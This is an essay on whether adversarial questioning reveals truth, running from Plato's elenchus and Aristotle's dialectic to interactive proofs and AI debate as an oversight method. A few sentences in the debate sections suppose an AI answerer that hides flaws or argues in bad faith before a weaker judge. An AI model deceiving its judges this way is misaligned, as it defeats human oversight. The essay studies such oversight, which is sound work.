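# Whether adversarial question-and-answer exchange can reveal truth

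## What an adversarial question-and-answer exchange is

An adversarial question-and-answer exchange is a rule-governed conversation in which one party defends a claim and another tries to refute it by asking questions. Greek philosophers used it for both contest and inquiry, medieval universities trained students in it, and lawyers, complexity theorists and AI safety researchers work with versions of it today. In each case, the hope is that questioning will defeat false claims but not true ones. Whether it does depends on what the rules allow and how well the people or machines involved perform under them.

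Plato's *Meno* contains a short example. Socrates draws a square for a slave boy who has never had a lesson in geometry. Its sides are two feet long, so its area is four square feet. Socrates asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be, and the boy answers that they would be twice as long. Socrates then draws a square with four-foot sides and asks whether it contains four squares the size of the first. The boy agrees that it does, and that four times is not double, so doubling the sides has produced sixteen square feet instead of eight. He tries three feet, works out that this gives nine square feet, and gives up: "Indeed, Socrates, I do not know." Meno, the boy's master, watches, and Socrates occasionally asks him what he makes of it.

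The boy is the answerer, who defends a claim and must reply under the rules. His claim that a square with twice the area has sides twice as long is the thesis. Socrates is the questioner. The statements the boy grants along the way are concessions, which Socrates may use against the thesis.

The boy and Socrates follow these rules loosely. Castelnérac and Marion (2013), in *Antilogic*, reconstruct a stricter game from Plato's dialogues and Aristotle's handbooks. It has two players. The questioner first gets the answerer to commit himself to a thesis, A, and then asks short questions, ideally ones that a yes or a no will answer. Each answer adds a commitment, meaning a statement that the rules hold the answerer to whether or not he believes it. Together the commitments form a scoreboard:

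{A, B1, B2, ..., Bn}

The questioner wins if he can infer from B1 to Bn that A is impossible, and the answerer wins if he avoids contradiction. The questioner may add no premises of his own, so an answerer who loses has supplied every premise of the argument against him. The Greek word for such a refutation is *elenchus*. Castelnérac and Marion call their conclusions rather conjectural, since no handbook from before Aristotle's gives a full picture of the practice, and they warn that other scholars contest every historical claim they make.

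Meno's part, that of the judge, varies most from one setting to another. A judge here is a third party who decides the outcome of the exchange and usually knows less about the subject than the speakers do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic*, the exchanges in the Academy, Plato's school, appear to have had judges or scorekeepers. Two players who know the rules can often manage without a judge because both can see a contradiction. A trial needs a judge or jury, and so does a debate between AI systems.

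### History

Socrates questioned his fellow Athenians in the fifth century BC, and by Aristotle's time, in the fourth, members of the Academy practised a formal version of this questioning. Medieval universities held disputations, in which a respondent defended a thesis against an opponent, and academic disputations continued into the nineteenth century. Questioning in court developed separately. Greek litigants pleaded in opposing speeches, as Castelnérac and Marion point out, and cross-examination as lawyers now practise it, in which they question the other side's witness, came later. In the mid-twentieth century the logicians Paul Lorenzen and Charles Hamblin brought dialogue back into the study of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* places this revival in a tradition running from Aristotle through medieval logic. In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff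 introduced a version to computer science in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, which described proofs whose recipient must actively ask questions and accept a very small chance of being convinced of something false. Complexity theorists call the powerful, untrusted answerer the prover and the party who questions and decides the verifier. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced AI debate in *AI safety via debate*, which proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge.

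### Three meanings of "revealing truth"

Socrates' questions to the boy do several things at once, and it is easy to run them together.

The questions show that a square with twice the area does not have sides twice as long, since doubling the sides makes a square that contains four of the original. The contradiction alone shows only that the answerer's statements cannot all be true. The thesis must be false here because the answerer's concessions, which are simple facts about squares and numbers, are true.

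Contradictory answers also show that a speaker does not know what he claims to know, even if his thesis is true. A second pupil might say, correctly, that the double square stands on the diagonal of the first one, and then concede that the diagonal of a two-foot square is three feet long. (It is about 2.83.) A square with three-foot sides has an area of nine square feet, but the double square should have eight, so the pupil has contradicted himself and exposed a gap in his knowledge. The principle behind this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it in discussing Aristotle, is that whoever knows a subject must have consistent beliefs about it. But a speaker with consistent beliefs may still be entirely wrong, so surviving the questions does not prove the thesis.

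Socrates cares a good deal about this second result. He tells Meno that before the questions, the boy would have been ready to tell everyone that a square with twice the area has sides twice as long. Now the boy knows that he does not know the answer and will want to find out.

Finally, an exchange can enable a third party to pick the right answer. Suppose a bystander who knows no geometry has to choose between the double line and the diagonal. Later in the scene, Socrates draws the diagonals of the four small squares. Each diagonal cuts its square in half, the four inner halves make up a new square, and four halves are two wholes, or eight square feet. The bystander could not have found this construction but can check every step. Courts and AI debate need this kind of help because their judges have to decide matters they could not settle alone. This is a weaker achievement in one respect,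 since a judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason. Guessing between two answers would also be right half the time, so researchers measure success as a rate over many cases and compare it with the judges' rate without the exchange.

### Best play and actual play

For each of these results, we can ask whether the rules favour truth when everybody plays as well as possible, and whether real players play that way.

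Logicians use game theory to define "as well as possible" exactly. A strategy is a set of instructions for one player that covers every position the game can reach. It is a winning strategy if the player who follows it wins whatever the other side does. Two opponents cannot both have one, because if each followed theirs, both would win. In a game with a fixed maximum number of moves, no draws and no hidden moves, exactly one of the two players has a winning strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo already knew this in 1913.

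We learn much less from a single victory, because the loser may have overlooked a good reply. In modern dialogical logic, which treats proofs as games between a proponent and an opponent, winning one play implies nothing about whether the thesis is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022), only a winning strategy counts as a demonstration.

In the bare form of the Greek game given above, the answerer has a winning strategy even for a false thesis, such as that the Moon is made of silver. He can imagine a consistent world in which the thesis is true and answer every question as it would be answered there, so he never contradicts himself. The same strategy works for any thesis that does not contradict itself. Perfect play under those rules therefore depends on consistency, and truth affects the outcome only if a further rule obliges the answerer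 to grant what is plainly the case. Greek players knew this strategy. In *Topics*, Aristotle mentions people who defend Heraclitus' saying that good and evil are the same thing. They refuse to admit that contraries cannot belong to one thing at the same time, although they believe it themselves, because Heraclitus' principles require them to refuse.

In games that involve chance, such as interactive proofs, no player can guarantee a win every time, so complexity theorists use two weaker notions. A protocol (a fixed procedure for the exchange) has completeness if an honest prover can successfully defend a true claim. It has soundness if the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. A protocol needs both, because a verifier could achieve perfect completeness just by accepting every claim, or perfect soundness just by rejecting every claim.

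Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, illustrate completeness and soundness with a conference timetable. An AI system claims that the timetable has no conflicts, and the organiser picks requirements at random and checks them against fixed records of speakers and rooms. A timetable without conflicts passes every check, so completeness is perfect. If there are J requirements and the timetable violates at least one, a single random check finds a violation with probability at least 1/J. Soundness therefore depends on the share of requirements violated and the number of checks. If there are a hundred requirements and the organiser makes thirty independent random checks, all thirty miss the problem about 4 percent of the time when the timetable violates ten requirements, and about 74 percent of the time when it violates only one.

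This assumes that the organiser never misreads an entry. If she makes an error on 2 percent of checks, and one failed check is enough for rejection, as in Zhang and colleagues' protocol, a faultless timetable survives thirty checks only about 55 percent of the time. The more checks she makes, the likelier she is to catch a bad timetable, but also to reject a good one by mistake, so the right number depends on how reliably she checks. Zhang and colleagues build their analysis around this trade-off.

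Irving and colleagues make the same distinction for AI debate. Their theorem is about optimal play before an algorithmic judge. They treat their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as an empirical question in any particular setting, to be tested with real judges.

People have complained about how these exchanges work in practice for as long as the exchanges have existed. One of the medical writers of the Hippocratic Corpus, whom Castelnérac and Marion quote, had listened to philosophers dispute whether everything is air, fire, water or earth. He reports that when the same speakers met before the same audience, nobody won three times in a row, and the winner was whoever spoke most glibly that day. He concluded that none of them had real knowledge, because a man who had it should win every time. He may have been right about them, but his inference assumes that a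 speaker with knowledge would have won these contests, and his remark about glibness is a reason to doubt that. Recent results with AI debaters are also mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the accuracy of human judges on questions about scientific and technological discoveries rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, while weaker AI models acting as judges did not improve.

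### Teaching, competition and shared inquiry

How people conduct a discussion depends partly on their aims. In the eighth book of the *Topics*, Aristotle distinguishes three kinds of discussion on this basis. In teaching, the learner should always state what he thinks, since nobody tries to teach him something false. In a competition, the questioner must by all means appear to affect the answerer, and the answerer must appear unaffected. In the third kind, the two sides work together to examine and inquire into a question. Aristotle says there are "as yet no articulate rules" for what the answerer in such a discussion should aim at or which premises he should concede. His predecessors had left him nothing on the subject, so he sets out to supply something himself.

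Aristotle proposes, roughly, that the answerer should grant a premise if it is more generally accepted than the conclusion the questioner is arguing for, and refuse it otherwise. On this view, good reasoning goes from the more familiar to the less familiar, so an answerer who follows the rule helps make the argument a good one even when it is going against him. The rule also protects the answerer, because if he has granted only what he should, the audience can blame his thesis for the absurdity at the end. Aristotle writes a chapter earlier that a good answerer makes the absurdity appear to be the fault of his position rather than his own.

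Aristotle, in *On Sophistical Refutations*, classifies arguments by where their premises come from. Didactic arguments start from the principles of the subject. Dialectical arguments start from generally accepted opinions and lead to the contradictory of a thesis. Examination-arguments use premises that the answerer accepts and that anyone who claims to know the subject must know. Contentious arguments start from premises that only appear to be generally accepted, or reach a conclusion that only appears to follow. A contentious argument can have the same questions and yes-or-no answers as a dialectical one, so an audience that cannot tell which premises are really accepted may side with the wrong speaker.

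Whether competition helps or hinders inquiry is still in dispute. A rival has a motive to look for flaws that a friendly partner would let pass. But he also has a motive to hide flaws in his own argument, and none to change his mind. In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, for example, an agent who abandons his answer halfway loses. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of debate with a cooperative procedure in which each of two AI systems could adopt the other's answer. Weaker judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with cooperation and 49.2 percent with debate. The comparison assumes that both systems follow their instructions and reason in good faith, which an answerer with something to hide will not do.

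## Refuting an answerer from his own answers

Plato's *Laches* contains one of the simplest examples of an elenchus. Socrates asks Laches, an Athenian general, what courage is, and Laches replies that a courageous man stays at his post and faces the enemy. Socrates objects that Scythian horsemen fight while retreating, and that the Spartans at Plataea fell back before they turned and won. He wants an account that also covers courage at sea, in illness or in politics. Laches then says that courage is a kind of endurance of the soul.

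Socrates now collects concessions. Laches agrees that courage is one of the finest qualities, that endurance combined with folly does harm, and that nothing so harmful is fine. The argument needs three statements:

- Thesis: courage is endurance.
- First concession: courage is fine.
- Second concession: foolish endurance is not fine.

If courage and endurance are the same thing, then foolish endurance is courage and must be fine, but Laches has said that foolish endurance is not fine. The argument depends on reading his thesis as a definition, so that every case of endurance is a case of courage. If he had said only that courageous people endure, he could have agreed without contradiction that courage is fine and that foolish endurance is not.

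Socrates suggests changing the definition of courage to wise endurance, and tests it on examples. Laches does not think a man brave for persisting in spending money when he knows he will profit, or a doctor brave for steadily refusing his sick son a drink. Socrates next describes a soldier who holds out because he has worked out that help is coming and that his side has more men and better ground. Laches thinks a soldier who stands against him in the opposing army is braver. He also thinks people who dive into wells without training are braver than skilled divers. But the untrained divers endure more foolishly, and Laches has already agreed that foolish endurance is harmful and courage is fine. He admits that something he has said must be wrong.

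The answerer could resolve the contradiction by giving up the definition, by deciding that the untrained divers are reckless rather than brave, or by deciding that a foolish risk is sometimes a fine thing to take. The contradiction does not determine which of these he should choose.

### The rules in Aristotle's *Topics*

Aristotle's answerers have less freedom than Laches, who answers as he pleases. Mendonça (2023), in *The Dialectical Syllogism in Aristotle's Topics*, reconstructs how the formal debate ran. The questioner opens with a problem of the form "Is X Y, or not?", and the side the answerer picks becomes the thesis. For the questions that follow, Aristotle rules out any that can't be answered yes or no, such as "What is man?", so a questioner who needs a definition has to propose one himself and ask whether the answerer agrees. The questioner therefore has to find every step of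 the argument, and the answerer can reject any of them.

An answerer who could reject any premise would be unbeatable. Aristotle's main restriction is that the answerer should grant premises that are more generally accepted than the questioner's conclusion. If most people reject the thesis, they accept its opposite, which is the questioner's conclusion, so the questioner must find premises that they accept even more firmly. If most people accept the thesis, the answerer has to grant every popular premise and any unpopular one that is less unpopular than the conclusion. Aristotle adds that when the thesis is the answerer's private opinion and people in general have no view on it, premises should be judged by the answerer's own beliefs.

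A separate rule covers generalisations. Suppose the answerer has granted that the best pilot is the one who knows his craft, and that the same goes for charioteers. The questioner may then ask whether, in general, the person with knowledge is best. The answerer may refuse only if he has a counterexample, and Aristotle calls it ill-temper to hold up the argument without one. The questioner must give his own instances before he demands an exception, and if the answerer finds a real one, he must withdraw that part of the claim and ask about the rest. For example, if the questioner claims that anyone who has lost his knowledge of a thing has forgotten it, the answerer may object that the thing itself may have changed. The questioner should then ask only about things that have stayed the same.

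This exchange can correct a careless premise, but only if somebody thinks of the exception. Aristotle says a premise is valid in dialectic if it holds in several instances and nobody can object to it. If a questioner points out that three, five and seven are prime, then asks whether all odd numbers above one are prime, an answerer who doesn't think of nine will grant the premise.

Aristotle also advises the questioner to hide the conclusion he is aiming for. He should mix premises that lead to one conclusion with premises that lead to another, and leave the premise he most wants until last. He should sometimes object to his own argument, since answerers are less wary of people who seem impartial. Aristotle remarks that a philosopher working alone needs none of this, because nobody will refuse him a premise for being too close to the conclusion.

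A questioner can have a good reason to conceal the conclusion he is aiming for. An answerer who sees it coming may deny what he believes to save his thesis, and Aristotle observes that people more readily say what they think when they cannot tell which answer the questioner needs. But he also recommends padding an argument with irrelevant material because this makes a fallacy harder to find, which helps a questioner whose argument is bad. The answerer's best protection is preparation, and Aristotle tells him to attack his own thesis before defending it in front of others.

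The rules even permit false premises, so a questioner can argue correctly and still defeat a true thesis. Doing so takes at least one false premise, because a valid argument from true premises cannot reach a false conclusion. Aristotle accepts this because the debates are for practice and examination rather than instruction. He also allows false premises against false theses, because a person may believe a falsehood more firmly than the truth and so be easier to persuade from it.

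### Why the argument starts from accepted opinions

Dialectical argument starts from what Aristotle calls *endoxa*, which are opinions held by everyone, by most people, or by the wise (all of them, most of them, or the most famous). Mendonça stresses that an opinion qualifies because people accept it. *Endoxa* can therefore include both scientific truths and widely shared mistakes. The premises of a demonstration, by contrast, must be true and must either be first principles or derive from them. Aristotle says that first principles should be convincing by themselves.

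Two people who disagree usually have no authoritative source of truths to consult, so accepted opinions are a practical substitute. Someone who knows what most people think can meet them, as Aristotle puts it, on the ground of their own convictions. An answerer who grants what everyone grants also cannot easily complain afterwards that the questioner slipped in a premise.

Socrates may have worked in the same way. Xenophon, who knew him, reports that he argued from the most generally accepted opinions because he thought this the safest course. Gregory Vlastos, whose work has shaped the modern debate about the elenchus, disagreed, partly because Socrates reached such unpopular conclusions. In the *Gorgias*, for example, Socrates argues that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, and Polus replies that nobody believes this. Ronald Polansky answers, according to the survey *Socratic Philosophizing*,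 that ordinary premises can have very unusual consequences. Polus rejects the conclusion, but he or others might still accept the premises. Polansky seems right about the logic. The slave boy in the *Meno* also granted only obvious things and reached a conclusion he did not expect.

### The problem of the elenchus

Vlastos's *The Socratic Elenchus* (1983) is about what he called "the problem of the elenchus". Socrates often says that he has proved a thesis false, but he has shown only that it is inconsistent with premises that the argument gave no reason to believe. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) makes the same point about the *Euthyphro*, where Socrates rejects a definition of piety and does not usually seem to consider that the other premises might be false instead.

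Socrates does notice the choice at least once. Potter (1993), in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, quotes a passage of the *Protagoras* in which Socrates has drawn two conflicting statements from Protagoras: that each thing has only one contrary, and that wisdom and temperance are distinct. Socrates asks which they should renounce, then rejects the second without showing why the first should stay.

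Probabilities help to show how much a contradiction proves. Suppose that a listener gives the thesis a 50 percent chance of being true and each of two premises 90 percent, and treats the three as independent. Before he notices any conflict, he should put the chance that all three are true at 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 40.5 percent. The questioner then shows that they cannot all be true. This leaves 59.5 percent of the original possibilities, and the thesis is false in 50 of those 59.5, so it is now about 84 percent likely to be false. In general, if the thesis has probability *t* and the premises have probabilities *q* and *r*, the chance that the thesis is false becomes

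(1 − *t*) / (1 − *t* × *q* × *r*)

With more premises, the product in the denominator simply gets longer. A few cases show how much depends on the starting figures.

| Thesis true, at first | Premises true, at first | Thesis false, after the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | two, at 90% each | 84% |
| 50% | two, at 60% each | 61% |
| 50% | ten, at 90% each | 61% |
| 95% | two, at 90% each | 22% |

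If each premise starts out 60 percent likely to be true, the contradiction barely counts against the thesis and leaves each premise about 49 percent likely to be false. Ten good premises count against the thesis no more strongly than two poor ones, because the error could be in any of the ten. This supports Aristotle's view that a needlessly long chain of steps is a fault, though he had other reasons for it.

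The last row describes someone who is already nearly sure of the thesis. He should become less sure but still think it more likely than not that one of the premises is wrong, even if he cannot say which. This is how most people treat Zeno's argument that nothing can move. Aristotle admits the argument is hard to solve, but says this is no reason to stop asserting the opposite.

The same calculation shows that Aristotle's rule about premises is too weak. The rule requires them to be more plausible than the conclusion, but the thesis is the statement most likely to be false only if the premises are more probable than the thesis. Suppose a popular thesis has a probability of 80 percent, which leaves 20 percent for the questioner's conclusion, and the answerer grants two premises with a probability of 30 percent each. These premises satisfy the rule, yet the contradiction raises the chance that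 the thesis is false only from 20 to about 22 percent. General acceptance is not the same as probability, and Aristotle does not claim that it is. His rule identifies the best available argument for a conclusion, but that argument may still be weak.

### Why the concessions might deserve more trust

So a contradiction can be good evidence against a thesis if there is some reason to trust the concessions more than the thesis. Vlastos thought Socrates had a very strong reason, because Socrates assumed that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its denial. On that assumption, if Laches took back a concession to save his definition, Socrates could always use another of Laches' beliefs to refute him again. Vlastos added a second assumption, that Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent. Together, the two assumptions imply that Socrates' moral beliefs are all true,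 because any false one would contradict true beliefs he also held.

Critics attacked almost every part of this. According to *Socratic Philosophizing*, Richard Kraut replied that Socrates has only so many arguments and cannot expect to find a new one every time an answerer starts again from different premises. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith asked how Socrates could have learned that the first assumption is true. Vlastos's answer was experience, but refutations reveal only inconsistency, so even a lifetime of them would not show Socrates that the beliefs conflicting with a false thesis were true. Brickhouse and Smith also objected that the true beliefs that conflict with a false moral belief need not all be moral. For example, the belief that one should give sick people whatever they ask for might conflict with one's other moral beliefs only once a fact about medicine is added. Socrates'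 moral beliefs could therefore be consistent with one another and still include a false one.

Potter's objection is simpler. A person may have only one true belief that contradicts a false one, and may discard the true one. He is then consistent but wrong, which the first assumption rules out. For the assumption to hold, everyone would need some true moral beliefs that they could never give up, and nothing in the practice of refutation suggests that people are like this. The defender of a silver Moon in the previous section could answer consistently forever, and Vlastos must assume that nobody could sincerely hold a false morality in the same way.

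Vlastos gave up much of his position in the same volume that published it. He conceded to Kraut that only the *Gorgias* contains any evidence for the first assumption. He now said that in earlier dialogues Socrates picks premises that seem eminently reasonable and that his answerers are very unlikely to take back. Vlastos also thought that Plato soon saw that experience could not justify the assumption and lost faith in the method.

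Kraut thinks there was never a special problem, because every argument has some premises that nobody has argued for, and one can prove something without being able to give a reason for everything one believes. Similarly, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates and usually the others present found the additional ideas so plausible that they were content to reject the thesis until someone came up with an argument against those ideas. This fits the arithmetic, since premises do not have to be certain to make a thesis unlikely. It also means that the result is only as reliable as the judgement of those present.

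Other scholars have looked within the exchange for reasons to give the premises more trust. Brickhouse and Smith later suggested that Socrates trusts them partly because they have survived repeated testing. Alejandro Santana argued that a premise has more evidential weight than the thesis because both speakers accept it, while only the answerer accepts the thesis. Agreement is some evidence if the two speakers reached their opinions separately, but much weaker evidence if both learned them from the same poets and neighbours, as Socrates and his companions often had.

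### Refuting the claim to know

Hugh Benson instead concluded from this difficulty that Socrates can refute only the answerer's claim to know what he is talking about, a view that *Socratic Philosophizing* sets out at length. Benson argues from two conditions that Socrates places on the exchange. The answerer must believe everything he says, which is why Socrates warns his friend Crito not to agree to anything against his real opinion. He must also be able to follow the argument. An answerer who meets both conditions believes both the thesis and the premises that contradict it. Socrates can show him at most that his beliefs are contradictory, and someone with contradictory beliefs about courage does not know what courage is.

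This reading has the further advantage of fitting Benson's view that, for Socrates, a person who does not know the definition of a thing cannot know anything else about it. On that view, neither Socrates nor Laches knows that courage is fine, and they have no known premise with which to refute a definition of courage. They can still discover that Laches contradicts himself, because they only need to compare his answers.

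Benson's reading has two problems. Socrates repeatedly says that theses have been proved false, so on this reading he regularly claims more than he has shown. And although Benson takes acquiring knowledge to be the ultimate aim, he finds it hard to explain how Socrates could ever do so by exposing other people's ignorance.

A more basic difficulty comes from Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him the principle, given in the previous section, that whoever knows a subject must have consistent beliefs about it. Bolton, in *The Aristotelian elenchus*, denies that Aristotle held it, citing a remark in the *Topics* that a falsely drawn figure can deceive even a geometer. While deceived, the geometer believes something that conflicts with principles he still knows perfectly well.

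Aristotle's example of a trap for experts is an argument by Bryson, who tried to show that a geometer can construct a polygon exactly equal in area to a given circle. In Bolton's reconstruction, Bryson first claims that if some things of a given sort are greater than a thing and others are less, then something of that sort is equal to it. He then points out that geometers can construct polygons slightly larger and slightly smaller than the circle. It seems to follow that they can construct one of exactly the same size. They cannot, because the general claim is false of constructible polygons, whose areas can come arbitrarily close to the circle's but never equal it. A geometer who correctly denied Bryson's conclusion might still accept both premises and so contradict himself. Bolton says this would show a lack of skill in argument rather than ignorance of geometry.

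If Bolton is right, contradictory answers do not by themselves refute even a claim to knowledge. The pupil who wrongly thought the diagonal was three feet long may still have known the theorem that a square built on the diagonal has twice the area of the original square.

Bolton thinks that Aristotle had a stronger kind of refutation in mind for testing claims to knowledge, the examination-argument, whose premises any expert must know. Nobody can know what is false, so the premises are true, and the thesis that contradicts them is false. In the formula above, premises with a probability of 100 percent reduce the probability of the thesis to zero, unless the listener started out equally certain of it. Bolton finds support in Aristotle's warning about the fallacy of false cause, in which a questioner blames the thesis for an absurdity that follows from other premises. This warning would make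 little sense if a refutation never aimed to show which statement was false.

Robin Smith and others hold that dialectical refutation shows at most that the answerer's views are inconsistent and that he therefore lacks knowledge. Bolton has the stronger argument about this strict kind of refutation, because requiring premises that an expert must know would serve no purpose if any inconsistency were enough. Bolton agrees that an ordinary dialectical argument may establish much less. The answerer may have granted popular opinions that he does not hold, and those opinions may be false, so the questioner may win without showing that the answerer is inconsistent or that his thesis is wrong.

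Bolton's account solves the problem of the elenchus by requiring true premises, but somebody has to recognise them. Bryson's general claim, for example, looked like something a geometer must know. Aristotle says that a skilled examiner can tell what a geometer must know from what only looks like it, and the value of the refutation depends on whether Aristotle is right.

### Can dialectic reach first principles?

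Aristotle also gives dialectic a more ambitious use. No one can argue for a science's first principles from within that science, because nothing in it is more basic. In the *Topics* he says that people must therefore discuss them through accepted opinions, and that in dialectic "lies the path to the principles of all inquiries". It is not obvious how this could work, because first principles have to be true and an accepted opinion may be false.

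One proposal is that dialectic justifies beliefs by making them cohere. On this view, a principle is justified if it fits the rest of what people think once the contradictions are removed. Bolton names Terence Irwin's 1988 book on Aristotle as an example of this reading. But Irwin thought coherence among common beliefs was too weak to establish objective principles. He argued that Aristotle turned in the *Metaphysics* to a stronger dialectic, which uses only premises that we have some further reason to accept.

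Bolton rejects the coherence reading altogether. Aristotle requires premises to be more accepted than the conclusion, so an opinion can be supported only by more accepted ones. The most accepted opinions therefore cannot get dialectical support. When one of them conflicts with a less accepted opinion, the conflict counts only against the less accepted one, whereas under a pure coherence test it would count equally against both.

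This is a good argument about the structure of dialectic, but it does not remove Irwin's worry. Opinions at the top of Aristotle's order may still be false, as Bolton himself insists when he discusses refutation. Dialectic is safer as a way to eliminate false principles. If someone proposes one, a questioner may be able to refute him from facts about the subject that even lay people know. The conclusion of a refutation is always the denial of the thesis, so each success removes one candidate and leaves the others. Even if every concession Laches made was true, he and Socrates have learned only that courage is neither endurance nor wise endurance, and they still have to find out what it is.

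## How a questioner who knows less can expose a false claim to knowledge

People often have to judge experts on subjects they do not know themselves. The Athenian assembly decided on war and peace after hearing from generals, and Melissa Lane, in a Gresham College lecture (2024), compares this to governments taking advice from climate scientists. Socrates was in a similar position when he questioned Laches, since he could not define courage himself. In chapter 11 of *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle explains how a person without knowledge can still test someone who claims to have it. He calls this examination, or *peirastic*.

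### Aristotle's one-sided test

According to Aristotle, a subject has consequences that a person can know without knowing its theory, but anyone who does not know them cannot know the theory either. For example, a patient who has taken the blood thinner warfarin for years may know that aspirin would make her more likely to bleed, although she could not say why. Suppose a man who claims to be a pharmacist tells her that the two are safe together. She can reason as follows:

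- Whoever knows pharmacy knows that this combination is dangerous.
- This man does not know it.
- Therefore, he does not know pharmacy.

He might instead say that every painkiller is safe with warfarin and then admit the danger. His own answers would then refute him, and she would know which of them was false. Socrates lacked this advantage when Laches contradicted himself.

Examination can expose a pretender, but correct answers do not prove that someone is an expert. The patient knows about aspirin without being a pharmacist, so the man could too. Inferring that he is a pharmacist because he knows something all pharmacists know would confuse "if A, then B" with "if B, then A". Aristotle lists this among the fallacies, with the example of people who see wet ground and conclude that it has rained.

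Questioners can also use principles that hold in every subject, which Aristotle thinks ordinary people know as well as scientists do. One is presumably that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. He observes that everyone, even an amateur, gives people who claim knowledge this kind of rough test, though he admits that what amateurs say may seem wildly wrong to the expert.

Scholars disagree about where an examiner's premises come from. Vlastos thought they came only from the answerer's own beliefs, never from generally accepted opinions. Mombello (2014), in *La peirástica socrática de Aristóteles*, argues that examination uses accepted opinions, as the rest of dialectic does, but differs in being directed at someone who pretends to know. Mombello's reading fits the eleventh chapter better. If the patient could use only the man's own beliefs, she would face the problem of the elenchus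 again.

### Can a layman test a doctor?

Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927) had already given an argument that laymen cannot expose a false expert by questioning him. Critias defines temperance as a knowledge of knowledge itself, and Socrates asks whether a person who had only this could tell a real doctor from a pretender. That person would have to question the doctor about health and disease, the subject of medicine, and find out whether his statements were true and his treatments right, which nobody can do without knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that only a doctor can recognise a doctor, and that craftsmen in general can recognise only others in their own craft.

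This conclusion is awkward for Socrates, who tests people's claims to know about virtue while insisting that he has no such knowledge. If only experts can test experts, then either he is hiding what he knows or his tests don't work. But a layman may be able to check some conditions that an expert must meet, such as giving answers that agree with one another. In a doctoral dissertation, Henry (2023) goes further and argues that Plato's dialogues contain a decision procedure for recognising experts. On this interpretation, Socrates is an expert in recognising experts, and this expertise supports his argument that nobody can be an expert in ethics.

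Aristotle would reject Plato's claim that judging a doctor's statements requires knowing medicine. A layman cannot judge most of what a doctor says, but he can judge some of it, and one serious mistake may be enough to expose an impostor. Plato's argument is much stronger against a layman certifying a doctor, because that requires judging answers from the whole of medicine. It also raises a real worry about exposing an impostor, since the layman may be wrong about the facts he uses as a test.

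### What ten correct answers are worth

In practice, experts make mistakes and pretenders often guess correctly, so an examination can only change probabilities. Suppose that an expert answers 98 percent of the questions correctly and a pretender 70 percent. A correct answer is then 0.98 / 0.70, or 1.4, times as likely to come from an expert. If the questions are independent, ten correct answers in a row favour the expert by

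(0.98 / 0.70)^10 ≈ 29 to 1

A questioner who initially thought the chances were even should now be about 97 percent sure she is talking to an expert. If she knows that nine out of ten people who make this claim are pretenders, she should be only about 76 percent sure.

A wrong answer is much stronger evidence. A pretender is 15 times as likely as an expert to give one (0.30 / 0.02), and it takes about eight correct answers to offset it. But if the questioner rejects everyone who makes a mistake in ten questions, she will reject about 18 percent of experts and still pass about 3 percent of pretenders.

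These figures assume that the pretender is badly prepared. If he has studied enough to answer 95 percent of the questions correctly, ten correct answers favour the expert by only about 1.4 to 1, the same ratio that one correct answer gave before. Such preparation may not be hard, because people can know the answers without learning the theory.

The questions may also not be independent. If all ten come from the same leaflet, a pretender may get all of them right or all of them wrong, depending on whether they have read it. In that extreme case, ten questions provide no more evidence than one.

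Finally, the questioner may misjudge the answers. If she marks one in ten incorrectly at random, ten answers marked correct still favour his being an expert by about 19 to 1. But an answer marked wrong now counts against him by only about 3 to 1 instead of 15 to 1, and about 71 percent of real experts will get at least one answer marked wrong. Random marking errors therefore do the most damage to her ability to expose a pretender, which was supposed to be the examination's strength. Systematic errors can be worse. If she believes antibiotics cure colds, she will mark a good doctor's answer wrong and accept the answer of a quack who tells patients what they already believe.

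### Refutations that are only apparent

Even a questioner who judges every answer correctly may see a contradiction where there is none. Aristotle lists thirteen fallacies that make an argument look like a refutation when it isn't one. Six of them depend on language.

| Fallacy | Depends on language? | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Yes | "Learn" can mean to acquire knowledge or to understand by using it, so people who already know their letters seem to be learning them. |
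| Amphiboly | Yes | "I wish that you the enemy may capture" does not settle who captures whom. |
| Combination | Yes | A man who is sitting has the ability to walk, so he can walk while sitting. |
| Division | Yes | Five is two and three, so five is both even and odd. |
| Accent | Yes | Pronouncing one Greek word with a different accent changes the meaning of a line of Homer. |
| Form of expression | Yes | "Flourishing" has the same form as "cutting", so it seems to be an action, although it is a condition. |
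| Accident | No | Coriscus is different from Socrates, and Socrates is a man, so Coriscus is different from a man. |
| Ignoring a qualification | No | An object that is half white and half black is white, and it is also not white. |
| Ignorance of what refutation is | No | Two is double one but not double three, so two is both double and not double. |
| Consequent | No | Rain makes the ground wet, and the ground is wet, so it has rained. |
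| Assuming the point at issue | No | The questioner gets the answerer to grant the conclusion itself in other words. |
| False cause | No | The questioner blames the thesis for an absurdity that follows without it. |
| Many questions | No | The questioner asks two questions as if they were one and takes a single answer for both. |

As an example of equivocation, suppose the thesis is that no evil is good. The questioner asks whether what needs to be is good. The answerer thinks of food and rest, and agrees. The questioner then asks whether evils need to be, and the answerer agrees again because he thinks some evils are unavoidable. It seems to follow that evils are good. But "needs to be" meant "is needed" in the first answer and "is inevitable" in the second. If it means "is needed" in both, the second premise is false, and if it means "is inevitable" in both, the first is false. The two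 opinions the answerer actually held therefore don't contradict his thesis.

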